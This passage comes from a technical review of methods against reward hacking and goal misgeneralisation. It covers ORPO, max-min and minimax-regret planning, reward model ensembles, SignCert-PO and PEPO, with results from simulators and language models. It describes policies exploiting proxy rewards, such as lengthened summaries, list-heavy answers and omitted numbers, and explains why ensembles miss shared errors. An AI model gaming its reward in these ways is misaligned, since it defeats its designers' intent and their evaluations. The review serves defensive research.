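Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy, and in traffic the loss was 25 times as large. ORPO beat the reference policy everywhere. In traffic and glucose, it closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it closed only 11%, so avoiding reward hacking there still left most of the possible improvement unused. (The last row is not a strict upper limit, since ORPO beat it in the tomato grid.)

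These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true return. A designer who could measure the true return would have little need of a proxy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that ORPO worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, which makes it less risky to choose a strength without knowing the true return. Some failures are also not visible in the medians. One variant, which penalised the KL divergence between the states visited, had a median of −1.34 thousand in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand, so at least one of its five runs must have performed very badly.

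### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues compared ORPO with max-min planning and with the linear version of max-min planning, here limited to weighted sums of the proxy's own features. They also ran ORPO with the longer training they gave their own classifier for estimating visit ratios. In the table, the reference policy scores 0 on every measure. The worst-case return leaves out pairs that the reference policy never visits.

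| Simulator | Policy | True return | Proxy return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | 16.91 | 3.41 | −19,600 |
| | ORPO, longer-trained classifier | 10.26 | 1.35 | −13,500 |
| | Max-min | 12.70 | 3.63 | −268 |
| | Linear max-min | 16.46 | 2.40 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −1.04 | 1.75 | −5,310,000 |
| | ORPO, longer-trained classifier | 1.18 | 1.18 | −4,460,000 |
| | Max-min | 1.25 | 1.25 | −63 |
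| | Linear max-min | 3.65 | 7.60 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | ORPO | 6,000 | 100 | −27.5 |
| | ORPO, longer-trained classifier | 6,300 | 116 | −8.8 |
| | Max-min | 6,300 | 103 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | ORPO | 6.28 | 6.83 | −1.51 |
| | ORPO, longer-trained classifier | 4.00 | 3.98 | −1.09 |
| | Max-min | 4.56 | 4.68 | −1.37 |

Max-min planning had the best worst-case return in three of the four simulators. In the tomato grid, ORPO with the longer-trained classifier did better. The max-min robot spent 0.001% of its time in unfamiliar state-action pairs, compared with 0.003% for ORPO, but this would offset ORPO's advantage only if such a pair could reduce the return by more than about 13,000, on a scale where the other returns are below 10.

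The results on true return, the measure that matters, are mixed. Max-min planning beat the original ORPO in the pandemic and glucose simulators but did worse in traffic and the tomato grid. The fairest comparison is with the version of ORPO whose classifier had the same training. Max-min planning did better than that version in traffic and the tomato grid, and the two were nearly equal in the other simulators. In the pandemic simulator, each of these two policies has a true return equal to its proxy return, because neither incurred any political cost, which the proxy omits. Linear max-min planning incurred some political cost but still had the highest true return.

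Training the classifier for longer improved ORPO's worst-case return in every simulator. In traffic, the original classifier's loss stayed at about 1.4, roughly what a classifier would get by always answering "50%" (2 × log 2, or 1.39). With longer training, the loss fell below 0.2 and the share of time the policy spent in unfamiliar pairs halved. The extra training lengthened glucose runs from about 7 hours to 37. It also lowered the true return in traffic and the tomato grid, which suggests that the weaker penalty had allowed some beneficial deviations from the reference policy.

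Liu and colleagues tested linear max-min planning with the wrong list of features. They calculated the worst-case return over weighted sums of features twice, first with the features of the proxy and then with those of the true reward.

| Policy | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
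| Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Linear max-min planning guarantees an improvement over the reference policy under the assumed features, but not under the correct ones. Under the correct features, its policy does worse than ordinary max-min planning in the traffic environment but still does much better in the pandemic simulator, so even an incomplete list of features was useful there.

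The weights in the worst-case reward are meant to help designers find the flaw in a proxy. For the max-min traffic policy, almost all the weight falls on the distance between cars, although the actual flaw was that the proxy used speed in place of commute time. A designer who relied on the weights would have changed the wrong part of the proxy.

### How much the worst-case scores show

Max-min planning trains the agent to maximise the worst-case return, so its lead over ORPO on that measure mainly shows that it optimises its own objective better than ORPO does. All fourteen trained policies in the first comparison still have negative worst-case returns, so an agent that kept the reference policy would have beaten them all on this measure. By the formula for the guarantee, the max-min traffic policy's worst-case return of −268 at r = 0.3 means that its χ² was about 80,000. Its proxy return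 was 3.63, so χ² would have to be below about 14 to guarantee an improvement.

So the proof does not explain why the true returns rose. Most likely the true rewards in these simulators are much milder than the worst ones in the set, and a rough penalty for leaving familiar behaviour is enough to prevent the crudest exploits.

Liu and colleagues also scored every policy on 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's features at each of several correlations, in addition to measuring the worst-case score, the true returns and performance on the test with hidden features. None of the methods optimises this measure, so it is better evidence than the worst-case score. In traffic and the pandemic simulator, max-min planning had the highest average and the smallest spread over a wide range of correlations, and linear max-min planning did best at some of them.

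### Choosing the correlation without the true reward

Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each simulator and converted each one into the matching penalty strength for ORPO. The table shows how many of the nine gave a higher true return than the reference policy did.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| ORPO | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

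A poor choice of r can therefore bring back the problem that the method is supposed to solve. (The count is somewhat unfair to ORPO, because the nine values of r translate into a narrow range of penalty strengths. With its recommended settings, ORPO did well in the tomato grid.)

Max-min planning with r = 0.1 did worse than the reference policy in all four simulators, even though assuming too low a correlation should be safe. In the glucose simulator, its true return was −169 thousand, compared with −80 thousand for the reference policy. An exact planner would at worst have kept the reference policy, so the problem is probably in the estimated visit ratios or the policy training, not in the uncertainty set.

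Liu and colleagues answer that their method can at least choose r without the true reward, by picking the value with the best worst-case return, whereas ORPO selects by true return. But a higher r defines a smaller set, so a policy with a positive proxy return gets a better worst-case score merely because r is higher. In glucose, the rule selected r = 0.9, which had a true return of −48 thousand, compared with −33 thousand for r = 0.8. In the tomato grid, r = 0.2 had the best worst-case return, but the reported results use r = 0.4, which had the highest true return.

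They also suggest starting with a moderate r of about 0.3 or 0.4, based on the traffic and tomato results. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, those values left max-min planning far below the reference policy. A more promising suggestion is to have someone judge the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, estimate r from those judgements and use the lower end of the confidence interval. The judge only has to assess ordinary behaviour, not foresee exploits. Their last proposal, which they have not tested, is to minimise the largest regret over all values of r. Regret measures how far the policy falls short of the best achievable at each value, so neither a harsh nor a lenient r would dominate the choice.

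### Minimising regret when two goals rarely differ

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. For example, a mouse may be rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, but in training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, and will then run there just as skilfully when the cheese is somewhere else. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal that nobody wrote down, and the agent can adopt it because the two goals require different behaviour in so few of the training mazes.

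*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives for this problem. A maze is "telling" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can earn a true return more than C below the best possible in that maze. A share α of training mazes and a share β of deployment mazes are telling, and all returns are between 0 and 1.

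Standard training maximises the average return over the training mazes, but only approximately. Suppose it stops within ε of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, the policies within ε of the maximum include one that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and falls more than βC short of the best average return in deployment. For example, if 1% of training mazes are telling, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the maximum could settle on this policy, which fails wherever the cheese has moved. The theorem shows only that this can happen; whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

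Minimax regret training instead has an adversary choose the mazes in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores reachable cheese in a maze, its regret there is large however rare that maze is in training, so the adversary keeps selecting such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The policy can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore in every mixture of mazes it might meet in deployment.

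Maximising worst-case return does not give this protection. An adversary minimising return would choose mazes where a wall blocks off the cheese. Every policy scores 0 there, so the mouse gets no learning signal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents this way, the agents did not become competent in any kind of maze.

The theorem assumes that training can include telling mazes and that the reward is correct in them. The robot on the lava map would not meet the second condition, because an adversary could generate maps with lava but the written reward would not penalise the lava. Regret calculated from that reward would be misleading. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognise this gap and leave it to future work. The theorem also assumes that the adversary always finds the mazes with the greatest regret. A weaker adversary loosens the bound in proportion to the regret it misses.

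In practice, an adversary has to find high-regret mazes by trial and error. The experiments used two versions, one that stores and replays the mazes with the highest estimated regret, and a stronger one, ACCEL, that also makes small edits to the stored mazes. They tested each version with two measures of regret. The practical measure subtracts the policy's current return from the highest return it has achieved in that maze. The other uses the exact best return, and calculating this is feasible for these small mazes but not for most real tasks.

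In the maze with cheese in the corner, agents given standard training learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of training mazes were telling. In a second task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed still reached the corner or the dish efficiently, which confirms that they were competent but had learned the wrong goal. In the corner task, both adversaries prevented the failure when 1% of mazes were telling. ACCEL with exact regret stayed robust in all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 was telling.

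The third task exposed a weakness in the practical measure of regret. The mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, but deployment mazes had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time collecting too many. Chests are scarce in the mazes that would reveal this mistake, so the mouse seldom achieved a high return there by chance. The practical measure therefore underestimated both the best possible return and the regret. As a result, ACCEL gave the mouse too little training in those mazes and did worse than standard training.

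When training included no telling mazes, replay could not help because there were none to replay. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its edits could create telling mazes, for example by moving the cheese.

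## Experiments with language models and learned reward models

The simulators in the previous section had a true reward that a program could compute, but chatbots do not. Their designers want answers that people would judge to be good, and asking people about every answer a language model writes during training would be too expensive. Most researchers who test defences against reward hacking in language models therefore use a second, more capable reward model in place of human judges.

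### A large reward model in place of human judges

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores throughout.

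The experiments used two optimisation methods, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the unchanged language model writes N answers to each prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Both methods move the answers away from those of the reference policy, and the KL divergence measures how far. Choosing the best of 512 answers gives a divergence of about log 512 − 511/512, or 5.2, and reinforcement learning can produce a much larger one.

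The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N sampling closely followed the curve

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Under reinforcement learning, β × log d took the place of β × d. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training labels, reached higher gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early.

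A gold model can score every answer at every stage of training, which no panel of people could do. Researchers can therefore test whether optimising against an imperfect copy of the gold model eventually lowers the scores the gold model gives, and which defences delay or prevent this.

An experiment that uses a gold reward model as its standard cannot show whether people would agree with that model's scores. People contradict one another and can be misled, while a gold model gives the same text the same score every time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo argued in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (2024) that human ratings give too much credit to assertive answers. If both the gold model and the proxy have learned that bias, a language model that becomes more assertive scores higher on both, and the experiment counts the change as an improvement. The gold model's training data are also limited,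 so its scores, like the proxy's, may become unreliable when optimisation produces text unlike those data.

### Combining several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the most direct form of planning against a set. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data from different random starting points and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. These are the three special cases of the effective reward described earlier. They also ran versions with 25% of the training labels wrong, to imitate the mistakes of human judges.

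With best-of-N sampling, the minimum and the variance penalty almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70% compared with a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, both methods always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to ensembles. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared a variance-penalised ensemble of three reward models with a single reward model. The ensemble did worse in all four summarisation tests and better in both tests of following general instructions. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a chatbot against ensembles of five reward models. Its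 gold score peaked at 0.94 using the mean of the ensemble's rewards and at 1.00 using the variance penalty. The same training algorithm with one reward model peaked at 1.27.

In both studies, the ensemble members were smaller than the single model, so the studies compared several weak reward models with one stronger one. Coste and colleagues instead compared five models with one of the same kind. Size does not fully explain the results, though, because the ensemble did no better when Ono and colleagues tried larger members in the summarisation test where it had done worst. Members can also make the same mistakes, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).

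### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A planner can also estimate uncertainty with only one reward model, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does for best-of-N sampling. The researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's tenth-layer activations on ordinary answers from the language model. This network predicts well for answers like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones, so its squared error serves as a pessimism penalty, which the researchers call caution.

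The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These problems have known answers, so the true reward is whether the model's answer is correct, and the experiment needs no gold model. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K questions, but also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

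| Test | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked and then fell by almost 8 points, while the combination ended 9.6 points higher. The combination did not fully prevent over-optimisation, since its accuracy also fell from a peak of 82.6%.

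The penalty alone accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points. On the other two tests the penalty did better without the reward model than with it, and on BIG-Bench Hard adding the reward model halved the accuracy. So on these harder questions, returning the most typical of the 512 answers worked better than also taking the reward model's scores into account. In such cases the proxy is not useful, and the designer would do better to discard it than to rely on the penalty to protect the planner from its errors.

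Part of the gain on GSM8K also comes from formatting. The prompt required the final number to follow a special marker. Most answers to easy problems contained the right number, but some left out the marker. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out such answers. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000. With the penalty, the answer dropped to 996th. The penalty may have caught the unusual format rather than the arithmetic mistake.

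The method was not very sensitive to its main setting. Final accuracy stayed between 79.8% and 81.0% when the penalty made up anywhere from 60% to 100% of the combined score. What the second network learned to predict mattered more. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's internal numbers with those of a random network, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. Four simpler versions of the second network ended between 81.3% and 82.2%, while the two with the lowest prediction error ended at 78.4% and 80.2%, probably because an accurate network also predicts well for unusual answers and so fails to flag them.

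Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting where the reward model errs only on unfamiliar features of an answer. If the familiar and unfamiliar parts of the score are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, best-of-N sampling without the penalty obtains 71% of the true reward that a perfect choice would obtain. With the penalty, this share approaches 100% as N grows. But the true reward in this setting keeps rising with N even without the penalty, so the theorem does not explain why accuracy on GSM8K fell.

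### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

A penalty for unfamiliarity lowers the score of every unusual answer, including good ones. Wang and colleagues argue that worst-case planning is too cautious for a similar reason and that planners should minimise worst-case regret instead.

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers, X, Y and Z, with proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The designers believe that the errors in these rewards add up to at most 2.

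When a planner maximises worst-case value, the opponent subtracts the full 2 from the policy's most frequent answer, so the policy loses 2 times its highest probability. Always giving X is worth 1 − 2 = −1 in the worst case, and splitting evenly between X and Y is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Giving all three answers equally often is worth 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is the best possible. The planner therefore gives the worthless answer Z as often as X, and the proxy's ranking has no effect on the policy.

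When performance is measured by regret, the opponent does the most harm by adding 2 to the reward for an answer that the policy gives too rarely. If the policy gives all three answers equally often and the opponent adds 2 to X, the best achievable reward is 3 and the policy earns 1.27, so its regret is 1.73. The planner minimises worst-case regret, at 1.05, by giving X about 53% of the time, Y 43% and Z 3%. It can give Z rarely because Z's initial reward is so much lower than the others. If the proxy is correct, this policy earns 0.88, compared with 0.6 for the even split.

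Wang and colleagues prove that the regret planner always earns at least as much true reward as the value planner in this setting if the proxy ranks all answers correctly. That condition rules out the worst kind of reward hacking, in which a bad answer gets the top score. If X is an exploit with a true reward of −1, an error of exactly 2, the even split earns −0.07 and the regret planner's policy earns −0.19. The regret planner does worse here because it keeps the proxy's ranking, which is wrong about X.

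A real chatbot has far too many possible answers for this calculation, so the training algorithm samples 16 answers to each prompt and adds a bonus to their proxy rewards. In its exact form, the bonus for answer y is

δ × exp[(R(y) − δπ(y))/τ] / Σ exp[(R(y′) − δπ(y′))/τ],

where R is the proxy reward, δ is the total error allowed, and the sum runs over all answers y′. The temperature τ sets how evenly the bonus is spread. High-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives get the largest bonus. The algorithm also increases δ as the policy moves away from the reference policy, since the proxy is likely to be less accurate there. In practice it replaces π(y), which is tiny for any whole answer, with the answer's share of the probability within the group of 16. The δ used in training is therefore a tuned setting and not a measured limit on the proxy's error.

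The chatbot in the experiment was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of answer pairs. The main baseline was GRPO, which samples a group of answers and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. PPO, an older algorithm, compares each answer with a learned estimate of the expected score. None of the methods used a KL penalty. Rewards in the table are improvements over the starting policy, averaged over five runs.

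| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one answer only | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

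Worst-case value came last of these methods and did much worse than no defence. It peaked at about the same distance from the starting policy as worst-case regret, so the difference between their results is not simply due to one method moving the policy less.

The comparison gives less clear evidence that regret itself helps. A simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one answer in each group, beat worst-case value but not GRPO or PPO, so the lead over GRPO depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on the choice of regret. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to set the initial δ and tune other settings, and a peak score assumes that someone knows when to stop training. Without a gold model, a designer would have to pay people to judge samples of answers, both to tune the settings and to decide when to stop.

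Over-optimisation was stronger and the methods differed more when the proxy agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs. All the methods had similar gold scores when agreement was 95.2%. A better proxy therefore removes much of the need for a defence, at least when results are judged by the gold model.

### Whether an update would change direction

Ono and colleagues apply the worst case to each training update instead of to the whole policy. In GRPO and its variants, an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group. If the reward model gets the sign of the advantage wrong, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

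The method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model would have to change for the sign to flip. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features h by a list of weights and adds up the results. If A is the answer's advantage and h̄ is the average feature list of its group, the smallest change to the weights that could flip the sign has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The uncertainty set contains every list of weights within a distance ε of the learned weights. In the worst case over this set, the advantage A becomes (1 − ε/Δ) × A, and the algorithm trains on this value.

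Suppose that two answers both have an advantage of 0.5 and that ε is 0.2. If one answer's features are at a distance of 1 from the group's average, its Δ is 0.5 and the algorithm multiplies its advantage by 0.6. If the other's features are at a distance of 5, its Δ is 0.1 and the algorithm multiplies its advantage by −1, so training makes the answer less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. In some of the experiments, Ono and colleagues set ε so that this reversal affected 40% of the answers in each batch. Reversing the advantage goes considerably further than ignoring doubtful answers, which would be the more obvious precaution.

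The uncertainty set is rectangular because the opponent can choose different weights for each answer. Ono and colleagues argue that the extra pessimism is useful here, because using a single worst-case list of weights amounts to training on one altered reward model, which shifts all scores along the same direction regardless of which advantages are fragile.

The table shows the percentage of the trained model's answers that a gold model preferred to human-written ones. "Worst-case reward" is AdvPO, an earlier method that plans for a pessimistic reward within a confidence region.

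| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Single reward model | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Worst-case reward | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
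| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

In both instruction tests, training against a single reward model left the language model worse than before, which counts as reward hacking when the reference policy is the baseline. SignCert-PO avoided this and had the best score in every column except summaries by Qwen 1.5B, where BSPO, a method that discourages unfamiliar text, did best with 78.3%. The differences on summaries by Qwen 3B are too small to mean much.

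AdvPO clearly beat the single reward model in four of the six tests, so worst-case planning is not always as harmful as it was in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The choice of uncertainty set seems to matter at least as much as planning for the worst case. AdvPO bases its set on the data that trained the reward model, while the set in Wang and colleagues' analysis allows the same total error for every prompt and ignores that the proxy is more reliable on some answers than others.

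Ono and colleagues also measured the failure that the method is meant to prevent. During training against a single reward model, the proxy's accuracy on the language model's current answers fell towards chance (50%). With SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%, and fewer advantages had the wrong sign. These results are better evidence for the proposed mechanism than a final score would be.

SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a penalty strength of 0.01, it won 60.0% of comparisons on Pythia 1B, against 21.0% for the single reward model, but with a strength of 0.001 the gold score collapsed under both methods. Its advantage shrank when the reward model had more training labels. As in the regret experiment, the researchers used the gold model to choose the settings for every method.

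### The worst correlated reward in a chatbot

Liu and colleagues tested their max-min method on a language model as well as in the simulators. The proxy reward came from a model with 70 million parameters and the true reward from one with 8 billion. They assumed a correlation of 0.4 between the two rewards. The linear version of the method could not be applied here, because each reward was a single score and not a sum of features.

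Liu and colleagues report that max-min planning had a better worst-case return than an ensemble of reward models, and that the ensemble only slightly improved true reward over the reference policy. As in the simulators, the better worst-case return is unsurprising. The ensemble's small gain in true reward is more informative, and it agrees with the later ensemble results described above. They suggest using an ensemble or another improved reward model as the proxy in max-min planning.

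### An ensemble without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of answer y, where π₀ is the reference policy. Over-optimisation can still occur, because the language model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons and may give high probability to poor answers that they do not cover.

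In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) built a worst-case version called PEPO. They split the comparisons into separate subsets and trained one copy of the language model on each, changing only a small number of added weights. An answer's reward is the lowest that any copy implies, apart from a correction that puts the copies on a common scale. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(reward/β). When the lowest reward is substituted into this formula, the reference policy π₀ cancels out, and the answer's probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any copy gives it.

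Suppose that three copies give one answer probabilities of 20%, 15% and 1%, and each gives another answer 10%. The combined policy gives the second answer ten times as often as the first, although the first has the higher average probability. To produce an answer, the program draws one from any copy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any copy gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the copy it came from. When the program draws from the first copy, it accepts the first answer 5% of the time and always accepts the second. The program is slow when the copies disagree. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.02 over all answers, it needs 50 draws on average to accept one. Barla and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation that combines the copies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

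PEPO's guarantee, like Uehara and Sun's, requires the data to cover only the comparison policy. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had similar guarantees but required the probability of each recorded answer under the policy that wrote it. Developers often don't have these probabilities, for example when the answers come from another company's model. The proof for PEPO covers problems with finitely many prompts and answers, and assumes that human choices follow a standard formula based on the difference in true reward between the answers.

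Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO for language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, much larger than those in the reinforcement learning tests above. Training each copy on a separate subset of the comparisons should make the copies' random errors more independent than training them all on the same comparisons, as Coste and colleagues did with their reward models. But each copy then learns from less data, and a bias present in all the human choices would still affect every copy.

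### What laboratories report using

Published accounts of large models describe simpler defences than most of those in this section. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rewards from running code, from checking mathematical answers, and from a reward model made by averaging the weights of several others. Averaging the weights gives some of the benefit of an ensemble while running only one model, but a planner can't then penalise disagreement between the models. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, because of reward hacking, the company trained for reasoning with rules that check the answer and its format instead of learned reward models.

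Ensembles are not more common partly because of the computing they need. Yu and colleagues say that organisations typically train only one reward model for each domain, since a good one takes about as much computing as the language model it is based on. Wang and colleagues point to two reasoning projects from 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, that trained successfully without a KL penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero used rules to score the answers. A checker with few errors gives the policy less to exploit, so a penalty for leaving the reference policy is less necessary, but this works only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

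## What happens when the truth lies outside the set

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the uncertainty set contains the true transition model or the true reward, but a set of a few trained networks almost certainly does not.

The damage is limited if the true environment lies outside the set but close to one of its members. Suppose that one member misplaces at most a share δ of the transition probability at every state and action. By Lobel and Parr's formula, with rewards between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, the lowest return over the set can exceed the real return by at most 1 at a horizon of 11 and 16 at a horizon of 50. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, observe that guarantees of this kind typically need a model that is accurate over the whole state space, but realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions.

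Errors that every member shares are worse. Suppose five reward models score an exploit 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, although its true value is 2. They score a good answer 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, and its true value is 4. The exploit wins by 1 on the mean score and by 1.9 on the lowest score, so cautiously ranking answers by their lowest score favours the exploit even more strongly.

If every reward model overrates an answer by c, the mean and the minimum both rise by c and the variance stays the same. Every pessimistic score in the family that Hahami and colleagues derived also rises by c, because adding c to R adds c to −β log E[exp(−R/β)]. Likewise, if every transition model in an ensemble predicts that a box will jump into the robot's hand, the box also jumps in the worst case.

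### Errors that survive a change of training

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models' errors differ when their training differs. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a "finetune ensemble" combines five that share a pretraining seed but have different fine-tuning seeds.

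The 25 reward models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy in predicting which summary of a Reddit post people preferred averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one of them was used to choose the best of 64 summaries. That model scored the chosen summary 2.21 higher than an average one. The gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining and 76% as large when scored by those with different pretraining, so reward models built from the same pretrained model share some of its errors.

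More diverse ensembles did better. With a larger T5 reward model as the evaluator, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the unoptimised policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Using the mean score, a finetune ensemble reached 87.3% and a pretrain ensemble 90.0%. The more cautious rule of using the pretrain ensemble's minimum score did slightly worse than its mean, at 88.3%.

Reinforcement learning put more optimisation pressure on the ensembles. The table shows the evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries at two strengths of the KL penalty. The weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point, so a lower score under that penalty means the policy has over-optimised.

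| Reward | 220 million parameters, penalty 0.03 → 0.01 | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.46 → −1.78 | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.59 → 1.73 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | −0.46 → −1.31 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 2.09 → 2.36 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | −0.34 → −0.82 | 1.85 → 2.04 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

Pretraining diversity prevented the fall at the middle size and reduced it at the smallest. It also takes a lot of compute, since each member needs its own pretraining run. The evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have missed some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a separately trained model, as the judge, they found more cases where further optimisation made the answers worse.

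They also identified five habits that policies acquired whichever member of the ensemble had trained them:

- A policy trained to be a helpful assistant began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, and about half of the answers after training against the ensemble.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary had in common with the original post also doubled.
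- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong.

These measurements show how common each habit became but don't measure the harm it did. A list can be a good answer, but lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the data, so the human judgements don't justify such a strong preference for them.

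Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and five reward models learn to add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points per unit of extra length. At ten extra units, the mean bonus is 10 and the standard deviation is only 0.8. Subtracting the standard deviation still leaves a bonus of 9.2, and the penalised score rises with length without limit.

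### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of this failure. They consider J judges, meaning reward models or language models that score answers, and first put their scores on a common scale. In the simplest version of their analysis, judge j's error on an answer is c + uⱼ, where c is an error that all the judges share and uⱼ is that judge's own. If these parts are independent and average zero, then

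variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Adding judges shrinks only the second part of the average error. The shared part c stays the same and doesn't affect the disagreement.

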